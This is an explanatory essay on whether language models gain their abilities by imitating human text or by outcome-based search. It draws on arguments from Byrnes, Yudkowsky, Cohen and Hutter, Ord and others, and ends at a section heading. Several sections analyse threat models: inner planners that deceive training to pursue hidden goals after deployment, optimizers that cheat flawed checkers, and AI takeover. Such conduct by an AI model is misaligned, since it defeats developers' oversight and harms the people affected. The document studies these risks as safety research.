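# Whether language models solve hard problems by imitating people or by searching for outcomes

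## What it means to solve a problem by imitation or by search

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It produces text one small piece at a time. The strongest models write software, prove theorems and carry out long tasks on a computer. They learned mainly by predicting text that people wrote, and many then went through further training that scored them only on whether their answers succeeded. Researchers disagree about which kind of training explains how the models solve hard problems. One view is that a model writes what a skilled person would have written. The other is that the model or its training finds whatever leads to success, whether or not any person would have used the same method.

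People who disagree about whether models imitate or search are often asking different questions. They may be asking where an ability came from, how the model uses it, or what the model pursues while using it, if anything. The answer may be imitation for one question and search for another. For example, a model might have learned a skill entirely from human text and still use it to weigh options.

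### How a language model learns

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training lowers a quantity called the next-token loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The formula averages, over a text of $T$ tokens, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gave to each token that came next. A token given a probability of one half adds about 0.69 to the total, a token given one in a hundred adds about 4.6, and a token given a probability of one adds nothing. The formula has no term for truth or usefulness, so if the text contains an incorrect sum, the model does best by predicting the error.

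Pretraining is the first and broadest stage, in which developers lower this loss over a huge body of text. They use gradient descent, which repeatedly calculates what small change to each parameter would lower the loss and makes those changes. The resulting base model picks up facts that the text states, such as the capital of Germany, and regularities that the text only reflects. *Where do you get your capabilities from?*, an essay on the sources of AI ability, gives the example of "2+2". Writers tend to follow it with the correct answer, so a model with some grasp of arithmetic predicts the text better than one without.

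Engineers call everything after this post-training. A primer from PyTorch, the project behind a widely used machine-learning library, describes it as the way to teach models to answer as people like and to reason. Yue, Chen and colleagues, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, set out the usual order: pretraining, then supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the loss above and changes the text, to chosen examples such as worked solutions. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, or outcome-based training, changes what gets scored. The model writes its own attempt at a problem, an automatic checker accepts or rejects the result, and training makes accepted attempts more likely. The quantity to raise is

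$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

which is the average reward $r$ over answers $y$ that the model itself writes to a problem $x$, with a reward of 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for any other. Human text has dropped out of the formula. It survives only in the parameters from which this stage starts.

Most recent models also write out reasoning before they answer. One reason this helps is that a forward pass, a single run of the network from input to next token, goes through a fixed number of layers and so a fixed number of serial steps. Each token the model writes and reads back gives it another pass. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that models under outcome-based training "spontaneously develop strategies" that look like reasoning to people, such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations and going back and forth over it (quoted in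 Willison, 2025).

### Imitation, and two senses of search

Imitative learning means training a model to predict what a person would write or do next, and then having it produce that prediction. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior" because people cannot do it. Someone who predicts a friend's next word is predicting a sound, but to say the word aloud, their brain must also work out what commands to send to the larynx. A language model doesn't have this second problem, because the token it predicts is one it can output directly.

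Outcome-directed search means considering possible actions and choosing among them by their expected results. Some writers call this consequentialism, in a sense unrelated to the moral theory. In a 2021 dialogue between the AI theorists Ngo and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky described the general task as finding a candidate with a high score, where one function maps the candidate to a result and another maps the result to a score. If $f$ gives the result and $s$ the score, the task is to find an $x$ that makes $s(f(x))$ large. People often act this way in everyday life. A person moves a chair in order to sit on it, but would leave it alone if they expected moving it to break it. The hard part is $f$, because choosing by results requires a decent model of which actions lead to which results.

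"Search" has a narrow sense and a broad one, and much of the argument is about which the word means. In the narrow sense, a system searches if it lists options, evaluates them and takes the best, as a chess engine does when it examines thousands of positions before moving. In the broad sense, a system searches if its computation selects by expected result, whatever method it uses. For example, one can solve $3x + 5 = 20$ by trying 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and stopping at the value that works, or by subtracting 5 and dividing by 3. The second method is search only in the broad sense, because it finds the number that satisfies the equation without trying any candidates. If the 20 is changed to 26, its answer changes from 5 to 7.

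That last property makes the broad sense partly testable. An experimenter can change the goal, or the facts that connect actions to results, and see whether the choice changes to fit. A fixed habit fails this test as soon as conditions differ from those in which it formed. The test is a matter of degree, though, and a large enough set of habits can pass many versions of it.

### Byrnes's argument that there are only two explanations

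In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), published in February 2026, Byrnes starts from feats that luck could not explain, such as an AI founding and running innovative companies for years or inventing new scientific paradigms. An AI that picked its actions at random would be astronomically unlikely to succeed. For example, if a task takes a hundred decisions in a row, each with ten options and only one of them right, random choices would succeed once in $10^{100}$ tries. So something must explain how the system finds the right actions.

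Byrnes holds that only two explanations of how a system solves hard problems work in practice. Either the system has something like desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them, or it has learned to predict what skilled people do and does the same. He puts reinforcement learning and planning algorithms in the first category and present language models almost entirely in the second. He later defended the claim about language models in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (July 2026).

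The argument rules out chance, but not a mixture of imitation and search. A mixture is the obvious guess for models that have gone through every stage of training.

Readers asked Byrnes where he had shown that his list of two approaches was complete. He conceded that ordinary programming also belongs on it, because a programmer can achieve impressive things by thinking a problem through and writing down the method, but he doubts that this leads to superintelligence. He added that if another broad approach plausibly led there, many people would be working on it and he would expect to have heard of it. This is reasonable support for the claim that only two such approaches are known, but weak support for the claim that only two exist.

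*Where do you get your capabilities from?* counts prediction of the world as a source of capability, alongside programming, search and imitation. For example, a network can learn from video how objects move. Such a network is mostly not copying a capable agent. It learns a model of the world, which the essay says is useful partly because it helps some other process choose. Byrnes responds similarly to the point that people learn from every surprise they meet. He says that prediction corrects beliefs about the world, while his two explanations concern the choice of what to do. That answer seems right as far as it goes, but it means that neither explanation may cover knowledge, which is much of what people call ability.

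One critic proposed two hybrids. In the first, a model would think at length, and developers would train its successor on the best of what it wrote. In the second, they would build a conventional program that calls on language models at many points. Byrnes answered that the successor would also learn its predecessor's mistakes and build on them in each round, and that the program would have to fit whole new fields of knowledge into the model's context window, which models handle badly. But he was judging whether these schemes could produce thousands of years' worth of scientific progress with no human input. A scheme that could not do that might still explain how a model solves a single hard problem in an afternoon.

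### Where the outcome-direction could sit

If a system's success is partly due to selection by results, that selection could happen during training, inside a single forward pass, or in the loop of writing and acting around the network.

*Where do you get your capabilities from?* finds search in almost all training. It counts evolution as a very inefficient consequentialist, and counts gradient descent as a consequentialist too, because gradient descent changes each parameter according to the effect on a score. That is fair, but if every trained network is the product of search, the word "search" doesn't distinguish between them. It is more useful to distinguish training methods by what the score measures, which is likeness to a text in pretraining and success in outcome-based training.

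Training on human ratings falls between imitation and search. When raters mark a chatbot's advice as good or bad, they rely on their own opinion, and nobody follows the advice to see what happens. The same essay therefore treats this training as closer to programming, where a person uses judgement to decide what a computer should do, than to learning from results. By contrast, a test suite that runs the model's code measures the outcome directly.

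Within a forward pass, whether a model imitates or searches depends on what its parameters compute. Ngo suggested in 2021 that systems trained mainly to predict would by default lack many of the mechanisms that people use to pursue goals. Yudkowsky replied that abilities overlap more than they appear to. He argued that nobody can build a system that drives red cars well but lacks the basic ability to drive blue ones, and he thought the reasoning that proves theorems might likewise carry over to handling tools and people. Ngo took it as support for his view that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could do some reasoning without being very agentic. Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 worked through the interaction of a great many memorised shallow patterns, and suspected that adding layers would not by itself change that.

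A model that imitates people might still contain a planner, since people plan and a good predictor of people has to get their plans right. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter accept that such a planner could exist and consider what it would do. A routine for means-end reasoning takes in a goal, a set of available actions and an account of what those actions lead to, and returns a plan. Their example is a plan for manufacturing computers by typing emails and drawing on a bank account. Computing this plan doesn't produce any computers, because someone still has to send the emails. Within an imitator, the plan is an intermediate result that helps predict what a person would do next, and Cohen and Hutter see no reason why any part of the network would carry it out independently.

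However, the surrounding loop can do the sending. Developers now let models run commands, read the results and continue, in systems called agents. A comment under Byrnes's July post shows how little this requires. A base model may well continue "I'm cold" with a remark about putting on a coat. If the model is connected to something that can fetch the coat, the same prediction becomes a step toward a goal, though one still derived from how people behave. Written reasoning can also contain search in the narrow sense. A model may write down three approaches, try each and drop two, while every token is the sort of thing a mathematician might write in a notebook. A simple program that draws a thousand answers from a model and keeps the one a checker accepts is also searching for outcomes, even if the model inside it is not.

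### A network that copies shortest routes

A small invented example shows how imitation differs from search. Four towns, A, B, C and D, are connected by four roads: A to B is 2 kilometres, B to D is 6, A to C is 3 and C to D is 3. A search program finds the shortest route between any two towns. For the trip from A to D, it adds up the distances through B (8 kilometres) and through C (6 kilometres) and picks C. Someone runs the program for all twelve combinations of start and destination and writes down the next town each time, in entries such as "At A, bound for D: go to C" and "At B, bound for C: go to A."

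Suppose we train a small network on those twelve lines with the next-token loss. It receives two town names and outputs a third. After training, it takes the shortest route every time, exactly as the program does. The network isn't given the distances, and it neither adds them nor compares alternatives, so it does no searching when it runs. Its skill can only be explained by a search that another program ran earlier. Researchers call this kind of training distillation.

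Then a flood closes the road from C to D. When the search program runs again on the new map, it sends the traveller through B. The network still outputs C, and at C it outputs D, because it was trained to match the twelve lines, not to reach D quickly. If the lines had come from a driver who preferred a scenic detour, the network would have learned the detour just as well.

If the training set instead covers ten thousand different maps and the input includes the length of every road, memorising no longer works well. To predict the program's choice on a map it wasn't trained on, the network needs some computation that depends on the lengths, and gradient descent may find one that adds and compares them. The network would then be searching in the broad sense, and possibly in the narrow one, even though the developers trained it only to copy. We therefore can't tell from the name of a training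 method what computation the trained network performs. A test like the flood, which changes the map and checks whether the network's choice changes accordingly, is a better guide.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, contains a real network similar to this one. The network proposes moves quickly, and it was trained to match the results of a much slower search through possible continuations. People who have thought carefully about it disagree on whether the network searches when it runs alone, mostly because they seem to be using the two different senses of "search".

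With language models, people play the role that the route program played. *Where do you get your capabilities from?* even calls consequentialism the root of all capabilities, because imitation only copies what someone else worked out. On this view, people searched for solutions over many centuries and wrote them down, and pretraining copied them.

### Why it matters, and what each view predicts

Whether a very capable system imitates people or searches for outcomes matters for AI safety because it affects how the system would behave. Cohen and Hutter observe that no human being has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that did so would be a bad imitation, which training discourages. Systems that optimise for an outcome aren't tied to human behaviour in this way. Byrnes argues that they turn mild aims into ruthless ones. For example, "it's good if the human is happy" becomes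 a drive to make that as probable as possible, even by forced drugging, and "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". People also pursue outcomes and are mostly not ruthless, but Byrnes attributes this to social instincts that evolution gave them, and says nobody yet knows how to build the equivalent into a machine. Imitation makes human conduct the expected result, but it doesn't guarantee good conduct, because the training text includes people who behaved badly.

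The two views also lead to different experimental predictions. If outcome-based training mostly makes a model more reliable at what it learned by imitation, then a base model allowed enough attempts should solve nearly everything that the further-trained model solves. If the training discovers new methods, the base model should fail at some of those problems however many attempts it gets. Byrnes has described results that would confuse him, though he says that being confused falls short of changing his mind. He would definitely be confused if a model trained on outcomes from a random start, with no pretraining, turned out not to be ruthless. He would probably be confused if a model's written reasoning were no longer in any known language and the model still behaved decently. He might also be confused if training produced results that had a probability of something like $10^{-100}$ in the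 base model under any sampling method.

Evidence from inside the network bears mainly on how a model uses its skill. A model that selects by results should represent what lies ahead, and its output should change if an experimenter changes that representation. Finding such a representation would not show where the ability came from, since imitating people who plan could also produce it. In games, simple copying suggests a ceiling near the strength of the players copied, although predicting a person's text or moves can in principle be harder than producing them was. Training on wins suggests no such ceiling. On the imitation view, a model trained only on old or restricted text should recombine the ideas in that text but not reach later ones.

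Success at mathematics is much better evidence of a system's ability than of its goals. In 2021 Ngo could imagine a theorem prover far beyond human level that had no goals about the real world. Yudkowsky allowed that a "shallow mind" with enough memorised patterns and enough depth of search might prove a theorem somewhat out of human reach. The behaviour of agents is better evidence of what a system is pursuing. An imitator should cheat about as often as a person would in its place, and in the ways a person would think of. A system that optimises for passing the checker should cheat wherever a flaw in the checker makes cheating advantageous, including in ways no person would have tried.

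## Whether predicting human text limits a model to human ability

Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a line of text can be much harder than writing it. (GPT is OpenAI's name for its language models.) He therefore rejects the argument that pretraining limits what a model can learn because a model trained to match human text gains nothing by being more capable than the people who wrote it.

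### Products of primes

Yudkowsky's clearest example is a list that probably exists somewhere on the internet. Each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the two primes, as in "4717, 53, 89". Whoever made this line picked 53 and 89 and multiplied them. A model reads from left to right, so it has to predict 53 from 4717 alone. The obvious way is to divide 4717 by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on until a prime goes in evenly, which takes sixteen divisions. With primes 300 digits long, a computer can still do the multiplication in a fraction of a second, but trying the smaller primes one by one would take far longer than the age of the universe. He doesn't expect a GPT to factor numbers that large. He argues only that predicting a text may take more ability than writing it did.

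The difficulty comes from the order of the numbers. If the line read "53, 89, 4717", the model could predict the last number by multiplying the first two, as the writer did. Tom Shlomi, replying to Yudkowsky, noted that texts often give an outcome before the details of what produced it, and that training on such texts can yield something more powerful than an imitator. Research papers raise a related difficulty. Scientists report the result of an experiment after seeing it, while a model has to predict that result using only the rest of the paper.

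Yudkowsky then applies the same reasoning to people. A person can make an arithmetic slip without effort, but predicting that particular slip requires knowing a lot about the person. An actress who reproduces the person's slips isn't necessarily as error-prone as the person. Writers also spend hours or days on a text, while a model has to predict each token in one forward pass, which he guessed takes about 200 serial steps in GPT-4. He concludes that the training task is harder than being a human. Because it is also a different task, he would be surprised if GPTs ended up thinking the way people do.

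### Easier ways to lower the loss

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, replied the next day. He agreed that the task has no human ceiling but thought that much of the reasoning was wrong. He argued that human brains also try to predict what their senses will report, and that the unlimited version of that task is as hard as the unlimited version of predicting the internet. Physicists at a particle collider are, in a sense, predicting their sensory input when they model billions of collisions, but nobody concludes from this that every brain understands particle physics. What a system learns depends on its design, data and available computation, and Kulveit thought that a system with limited resources would use few of them on predictions that require a lot of computation for little benefit.

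The list of primes shows what he means. Suppose that every line uses two different two-digit primes, smaller first, and that all pairs are equally common. There are 210 such pairs, so a model that has learned only this gives the right pair a probability of 1/210, which adds 5.3 to the loss. A model that has also learned how last digits multiply can rule out most pairs. If the product ends in 7, the primes must end in 1 and 7 or in 3 and 9, which leaves 55 pairs and a loss of 4.0. If the model has also learned roughly which pairs give a product in the four thousands, only six remain, and the loss is 1.8. Factoring would bring the loss to zero, but these clues alone achieve two-thirds of that improvement. With 300-digit primes the clues help very little, and the model would reduce its loss more by using its parameters to predict other text.

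A second example of Yudkowsky's shows that good prediction can make a model worse at writing. A hash function turns a text into a string of random-looking characters that is easy to compute but extremely hard to turn back into the text. The example is a list of texts, each preceded by its hash. A person with a laptop could produce such a list by choosing the texts, computing their hashes and printing each hash before its text. A commenter under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* explained why a model would not learn to do this. The loss depends on the exact line in the document, so the model gains nothing from a valid hash of some other text. It does best by giving each possible character a probability equal to its usual frequency, one in 64 in the commenter's example. When it writes its own list, the hashes don't match the texts. Another commenter correctly objected that even a tiny improvement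 in the chance of guessing the right text would lower the loss a little, but that gain is too small for the model to learn from.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that a task can be very hard to do perfectly even if a program that does it imperfectly has learned little. His example was a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But a program that wins a third of its games has learned nothing impressive, because random play does as well. Christiano thought that reaching GPT-4's level at GPT-4's task was probably much easier than reaching a human's level at the human task.

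Yudkowsky answered that he had meant only to refute the argument for a ceiling at human ability, and that being human is not enough to solve a GPT's task. Kulveit still objected to the comparison, since a phone can store 50,000 random digits and nobody calls it smarter than a person for that. A later commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* gave what seems to be the best reading of the argument, which is that once a model predicts as well as an able person would, becoming more capable can still lower its loss, so training still pushes it to improve.

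The criticism doesn't refute that step, which is enough to refute the simple argument for a ceiling. Real training runs may still not get past human level, because they may run out of data, computation or parameters first. It also doesn't follow that a model will think differently from a person. Kulveit pointed out that the most efficient way to predict someone's systematic mistakes is often to go through the same process that led to them.

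### Prediction through imitation

Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that a GPT is best thought of as a predictor, but asked whether it does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a person would say or *by* predicting it. A model forecasting how a news story will end could predict the ending directly, or it could predict what a person would write while reasoning toward a forecast and use that person's conclusion. If the second forecast is better, some of the model's ability comes from copying human steps of thought, which lead to correct conclusions for the same reasons they do in people. Christiano expected an extremely strong predictor to have little use for such copying, but thought AI would transform the world well before models got that strong.

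This distinction matters more to the question of imitation versus search than whether human ability is a ceiling. A model that directly predicts how a news story ends may be using regularities that no person has noticed, while one that writes out its reasoning is using a human method, at least until outcome-based training changes the reasoning. The same network can do both, and Christiano thought each would be better in some ways, because a model has absorbed a lot of knowledge about news stories that people lack.

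In a footnote to *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes objects to the actress analogy. He thinks Yudkowsky has in mind the human kind of prediction, after which a person still has to decide what to do. An actress knows what her character would say and chooses to say it, but a base model just outputs its prediction. This is a good reason not to assume that a model contains a hidden performer, but it doesn't affect the argument about whether prediction limits a model to human ability, because a list of primes would be just as hard to predict without an actress. Byrnes also warns against the opposite mistake of assuming that models behave just like humans, since they may generalise in unhuman ways and much of their training text is fiction or dumps of data.

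There is another gap between predicting and producing. One commenter set out an argument by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, that a model's errors accumulate when it writes. Every token it produces may take it slightly further from the human text it learned to continue. If each token has a probability $e$ of being a mistake, a text of $n$ tokens is free of mistakes with probability

$$(1-e)^n$$

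If $e$ is one in a thousand, the chance of making no errors is 37 percent over 1,000 tokens and less than 1 percent over 5,000. Halving the error rate only doubles the length the model can write with the same chance of making no errors. The commenter's example was a chess commentary in which the model wrongly writes that the queen was captured and then continues as if it had been.

The formula assumes that one mistake ruins everything after it. Other commenters answered that models can notice and correct their mistakes in written reasoning. The assumption also fails in practice, since models now work through long tasks on a computer. But LeCun's argument does identify a gap in human text, which rarely shows how to recover from a language model's mistakes. In outcome-based training, the model continues from its own text, mistakes included, so it can learn to recover from them.

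### The simulators view

Yudkowsky ends his essay by denying that GPTs are imitators or simulators. The term "simulators" comes from *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, who was then working at the AI company Conjecture. The blogger Scott Alexander explains in *Janus' Simulators* that earlier theorists had expected a powerful AI to be an agent that pursues a goal, a genie that carries out orders, or an oracle that answers questions. Janus argued that a GPT is none of these.

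Janus compares the trained model to the laws of physics, which govern how a person moves but have no goals of their own. Similarly, a model holds general rules for how text continues, and the prompt supplies the situation they apply to. If the prompt opens a story about a detective and a thief, the model writes the detective's plans to catch the thief and the thief's plans to escape. It has neither character's goal and will write either ending. Janus claims more generally that a predictor can simulate agents with any objective and any degree of skill, up to the limit of the model's own power.

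It is less clear how capable the characters can be. Cohen and Hutter consider a model that has come to treat its own output as a story about a superintelligent AI. The human author whom the model imitates doesn't know how to take over the world, so the story will describe the takeover in general terms, without a working plan. Cohen and Hutter conclude that a good prediction of the story won't contain a working plan either. The same should apply to a prompt that asks for the work of the greatest mathematician who ever lived. A model that predicts well will write what a human author would write for that character. This limits role-play as a source of new ability, because a story about a genius usually shows no more ability than its author had. It doesn't conflict with the prime-number example, since the list of primes does contain correct answers that are hard to predict.

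Janus also argues that a pure predictor should have no drive to control what happens, because during training it never writes the text it reads next, so nothing rewards it for influencing that text. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* describes how a model could still be selected for its influence. Suppose a model finds a very good way to explain a formula. Many people learn the explanation from a chatbot and repeat it in papers and blogs, which developers then include in the next model's training text. Training now favours whatever computation produced the explanation, because it predicts the new text well. Over several rounds, this process would select computations by outcome, favouring those that make the world's writing more like their own output, even without a reward signal. The effect is probably weak, since it feeds back only when developers train a new model and most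 text has other causes. Outcome-based training departs from janus's premise much more directly, because there the model does write the text it reads next.

### The training task and the mechanism

All of these arguments start from the training task. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), Alexander warns against inferring how a model works from the task it was trained on. Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, but someone working on a maths problem isn't thinking about reproduction, and a monk can use the same evolved brain to choose celibacy. Alexander adds that the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input. A child therefore learns addition partly by predicting what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but still ends up doing addition.

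His example from a language model concerns line breaks. Researchers at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude predicts where a line of text will end, which is literally next-token prediction. The model has to track how many characters are already in the line. It represents such quantities as positions on spiral curves in a six-dimensional space and compares them by rotating the curves. No one would expect this from the phrase "next-token prediction." *Against LLM Reductionism* argues, more cautiously, that training on next-token prediction profoundly shapes what models write but doesn't tell us how they work inside.

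Byrnes accepts that brains learn by predicting their senses, but argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that competent human action comes from reward, and that people imitate others only when they want to. If he is right, the parallel between people and language models is weaker, because people, unlike a base model, don't get their actions from prediction. But Alexander's main point doesn't depend on the parallel. Calling a model a next-token predictor doesn't rule out a planner inside it, though it isn't evidence for one either.

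### Whether a planner could form inside an imitator

Training on human text rewards a model for correctly inferring people's plans, and perhaps for being able to make plans itself. A reader who works out that the writer of a letter wants a loan to buy a house can better predict the next paragraph.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Hubinger and colleagues, gives another argument for an internal planner. It argues that training tends to favour simple solutions, and that a search procedure is more compact than a long list of responses. In the example of the ten thousand road maps, one method for finding routes takes less space than a stored route for every map. The method also works out the features of each new map when it runs, so training doesn't have to put them in beforehand.

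*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, an essay from 2022, replies that this argument confuses two meanings of "simple". The shortest program for a task is often a search, because a programmer can write "try everything and keep the best" in a few lines. But that program may take far too long to run, and a measure of simplicity based only on length leaves out running time. Gradient descent adjusts a computation of fixed size, which the essay illustrates with 50 serial steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Any computation the network uses to compare candidates is unavailable for improving a direct guess. If looking one move ahead took ten serial steps, planning six moves would take 60, more than the 50 available. The essay concludes that gradient descent will produce a large collection of learned rules of thumb more often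 than a search.

The author allows for exceptions such as a randomly generated maze, where search may be the best use of the budget because there are few regularities for a rule of thumb to use. The argument also covers only search in the narrow sense of considering alternatives. A thermostat doesn't do this, since it just compares the temperature with a target and acts on the difference. The author accepts that gradient descent may well produce elaborate versions of that mechanism.

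Critics of the essay objected mainly to this narrow sense of "search". John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, replied that a search is any general method that takes in a problem and returns a good plan, and that efficient methods spend little effort on listing actions. People who solve hard problems mostly think about subproblems and analogies. The essay's author agreed that people directly evaluate perhaps a few dozen possibilities, and so called human problem-solving "not very search-like". By then the two sides agreed on much of how people solve problems, but not on whether to call it search. Another commenter expected a mixture of rules of thumb that narrow the options and a small search over those that remain.

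The limit on serial steps also applies only to a single forward pass, and a model can take more steps by writing out its reasoning. So the essay gives a decent reason to doubt that a network runs a long search before each token, but hardly any to doubt that a model searches in its written reasoning. The essay also doesn't rule out short plans within a pass, which researchers have to look for by examining networks directly.

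### A planner with aims of its own

A planner that helps a model predict people is different from one that uses the model for its own ends. One argument is that the second kind could arise by accident, because "achieve X" is a simpler rule than "achieve X the way a person would", and a learner that prefers simple rules might adopt it. Cohen and Hutter answer that a predictor has to fit all of its data, which include many people who plan imperfectly. The rule "take the shortest route", for example, doesn't fit a driver who takes a scenic detour. They grant that the two rules would be indistinguishable if every recorded action were optimal, but say that people couldn't assemble such a dataset because they can't recognise optimal actions in general. A search program can assemble one in narrow areas, as with the twelve shortest routes between towns, so this answer is stronger for human text than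 for distillation.

The more worrying route is deception. Hubinger and colleagues described a planner that behaves as training demands so that it survives training, then pursues its own goal once developers deploy the model. Cohen and Hutter examine what this would require in an imitator. One part of the network has to compute what a person would do, or the predictions would be bad. Another part, the planner, has to decide whether to pass that answer on. During training, the planner's only useful decision is to pass it on every time. Gradient descent should therefore replace the planner with a constant "yes", or use its parameters for something that improves prediction, such as spotting exceptions. The planner can't prevent this by behaving well, because gradient descent would still update its parameters.

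They also argue that nothing in such a planner's experience would lead it to believe that its choices affect the outside world. It developed because it helped a computation end in an accurate prediction, and none of its choices has ever had a visible effect outside that computation. The simplest account of its actions is that their effects end when the prediction comes out. To plan against people, it would need a more complicated account, which its experience doesn't support over the simpler one.

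Cohen and Hutter say that the argument about gradient descent is not conclusive, because it depends on the network's design, such as whether the planner and the imitating part share parameters. They think the planning function would still gradually disappear if they did, much as a network that had learned to recognise both pictures and music would lose the music if its developers went on training it only with pictures. But the pressure to remove planning depends on how much the freed parameters could improve prediction, and in a very large network the improvement might be slight. The argument about beliefs also weakens if model-written text keeps returning as training data, since the data would then contain traces of how earlier models' outputs affected the world.

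Both arguments assume that training rewards only prediction. They give reason to doubt that pretraining alone would produce a planner with independent aims, but they don't apply to a model later rewarded for results. Developers often try to keep some of the safety of imitation by penalising the model when its probabilities move too far from those of the base model. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, argue that this penalty is unreliable when the base model only predicts the behaviour developers trust.

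## How much each kind of training can teach

In pretraining, a model gets feedback on every token it predicts, while in outcome-based training it may write a million tokens before a checker accepts or rejects the result. Some writers conclude from this difference that imitation must account for most of what a model can do. But outcome-based training improves models very quickly, which would be odd if it taught them almost nothing.

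### Information per token

Information theory measures how much an event reveals by how unlikely it was. An event with probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so a coin toss carries one bit and a draw from 65,536 equally likely options carries 16. The philosopher Toby Ord used this measure to compare the two kinds of training in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). (RL is short for reinforcement learning.)

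GPT-3 and GPT-4 choose among roughly 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, so each token of training text gives them at most about 16 bits of information. This falls to about 11 bits once the model has learned how common each token is. For most of pretraining, the model can predict the next token fairly well from the earlier text, and Ord puts the figure at about 3 bits. He checked this against GPT-4, which he assumes has about $10^{12}$ parameters that can store $3\times10^{13}$ bits and was trained on about $10^{13}$ tokens. That comes to 3 bits of storage per token.

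A verdict of success or failure carries much less. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, a verdict gives on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. The maximum is one bit, when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1 percent the verdict gives 0.08 bits, and at 0.1 percent it gives 0.01.

These fractions of a bit are also spread over a whole attempt. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, first used about 12,000 tokens on a competition maths problem, and a later version used about 23,000. Using 10,000 as a round number, Ord gets less than 0.0001 bits per token, which is 30,000 times less than 3 bits. He guesses that long tasks on a computer take a million tokens per attempt, which makes the ratio three million.

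Ord notes that these figures are upper limits, and that a model may not learn all the information available. Developers can also give partial marks instead of only pass or fail, and much of the information in text is nearly worthless, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. He still thinks a ratio near a million probably matters in practice. His best guess is that outcome-based training succeeds anyway because it teaches narrow skills in great depth. For example, DeepMind's Go program was far better than any person at Go but could not play even tic-tac-toe. He therefore expected newer models to improve mainly at what developers trained them on, with fewer of the unplanned abilities that appeared in GPT-3 and GPT-4.

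The simplest form of outcome-based training also provides one bit of information per attempt. A commenter under Byrnes's July 2026 essay listed methods that provide more information and that AI companies probably use. In one, a person gives the model hints until it solves a problem, and the model then trains on the solution with the hints removed. This provides far more than one bit, but it is partly imitation.

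### Byrnes's accounting

Byrnes used figures of this kind in that essay to argue that most of what language models do still comes from imitation. He wrote that if outcome-based training takes half of all training compute, it might supply only 0.01 percent of the information. He compared outcome-based training to an elephant and imitative learning to Mount Everest. He also noted that companies still pay for more text to imitate, probably including experts' worked reasoning, and that models' own written reasoning is still mostly readable.

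He also proposed measuring "bits of selection", meaning how much each stage of training raises the probability of success. A stage that raises it from $p_0$ to $p_1$ contributes $\log_2(p_1/p_0)$ bits. In his made-up example, an untrained model succeeds at a task once in $10^{100}$ attempts. That is the chance of producing one particular answer of 20 tokens by picking each token at random from 100,000. Pretraining raises the success rate to 0.1 percent, and outcome-based training raises it to 90 percent:

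$$\log_2\frac{10^{-3}}{10^{-100}} \approx 322 \qquad\qquad \log_2\frac{0.9}{0.001} \approx 10$$

Imitation accounted for 97 percent of the total on this measure. The 0.1 percent figure is broadly consistent with Yue and colleagues' finding that base models, given enough attempts, could solve most of the problems that the further-trained models solved.

Byrnes says it would be absurd to claim that outcome-based training is unimportant. A model that works nine times in ten is useful in ways that one that works once in a thousand is not. One of his headings originally said that an hour of chip time spent on outcome-based training should contribute far less to a model's capabilities than an hour spent on imitation. After a reader asked why companies would then spend so much on it, Byrnes changed the heading to the much weaker claim that the hour conveys far less information, which is the claim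 the arithmetic supports.

He also suggested that outcome-based training would account for about 0.01 percent of the changes to the model's parameters, unless the two stages used very different learning rates. A commenter objected that this doesn't follow. When the checker accepts an attempt, training raises the probability of every token in it, much as pretraining on the same text would. The update can be large even though the verdict provides only one bit, because the rest of the information comes from the attempt itself.

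The number of bits of selection depends heavily on where the count starts. Most of the 322 bits are for producing sensible text at all, which even a base model that is hopeless at the task can do. A weak base model that succeeds once in $10^{12}$ attempts would already have 292 of the 322 bits. Counting from that model, better pretraining contributes 30 bits and outcome-based training 10, a ratio of three to one.

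The length of the task matters too. Byrnes describes a problem that takes 20 correct steps in a row, where the base model gets each step right 10 percent of the time. It would solve the problem once in $10^{20}$ attempts, which in practice means never. If outcome-based training raises each step to 95 percent, the model solves the problem 36 percent of the time, a gain of 65 bits. Byrnes says nobody would reasonably call this a new way of solving the problem, since the base model could already take every step. He also says longer answers lower the untrained model's chances, so imitation keeps its lead. He seems right on both points, but outcome-based training still lets the model solve a problem it would never have solved before.

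### Why a few bits can do so much

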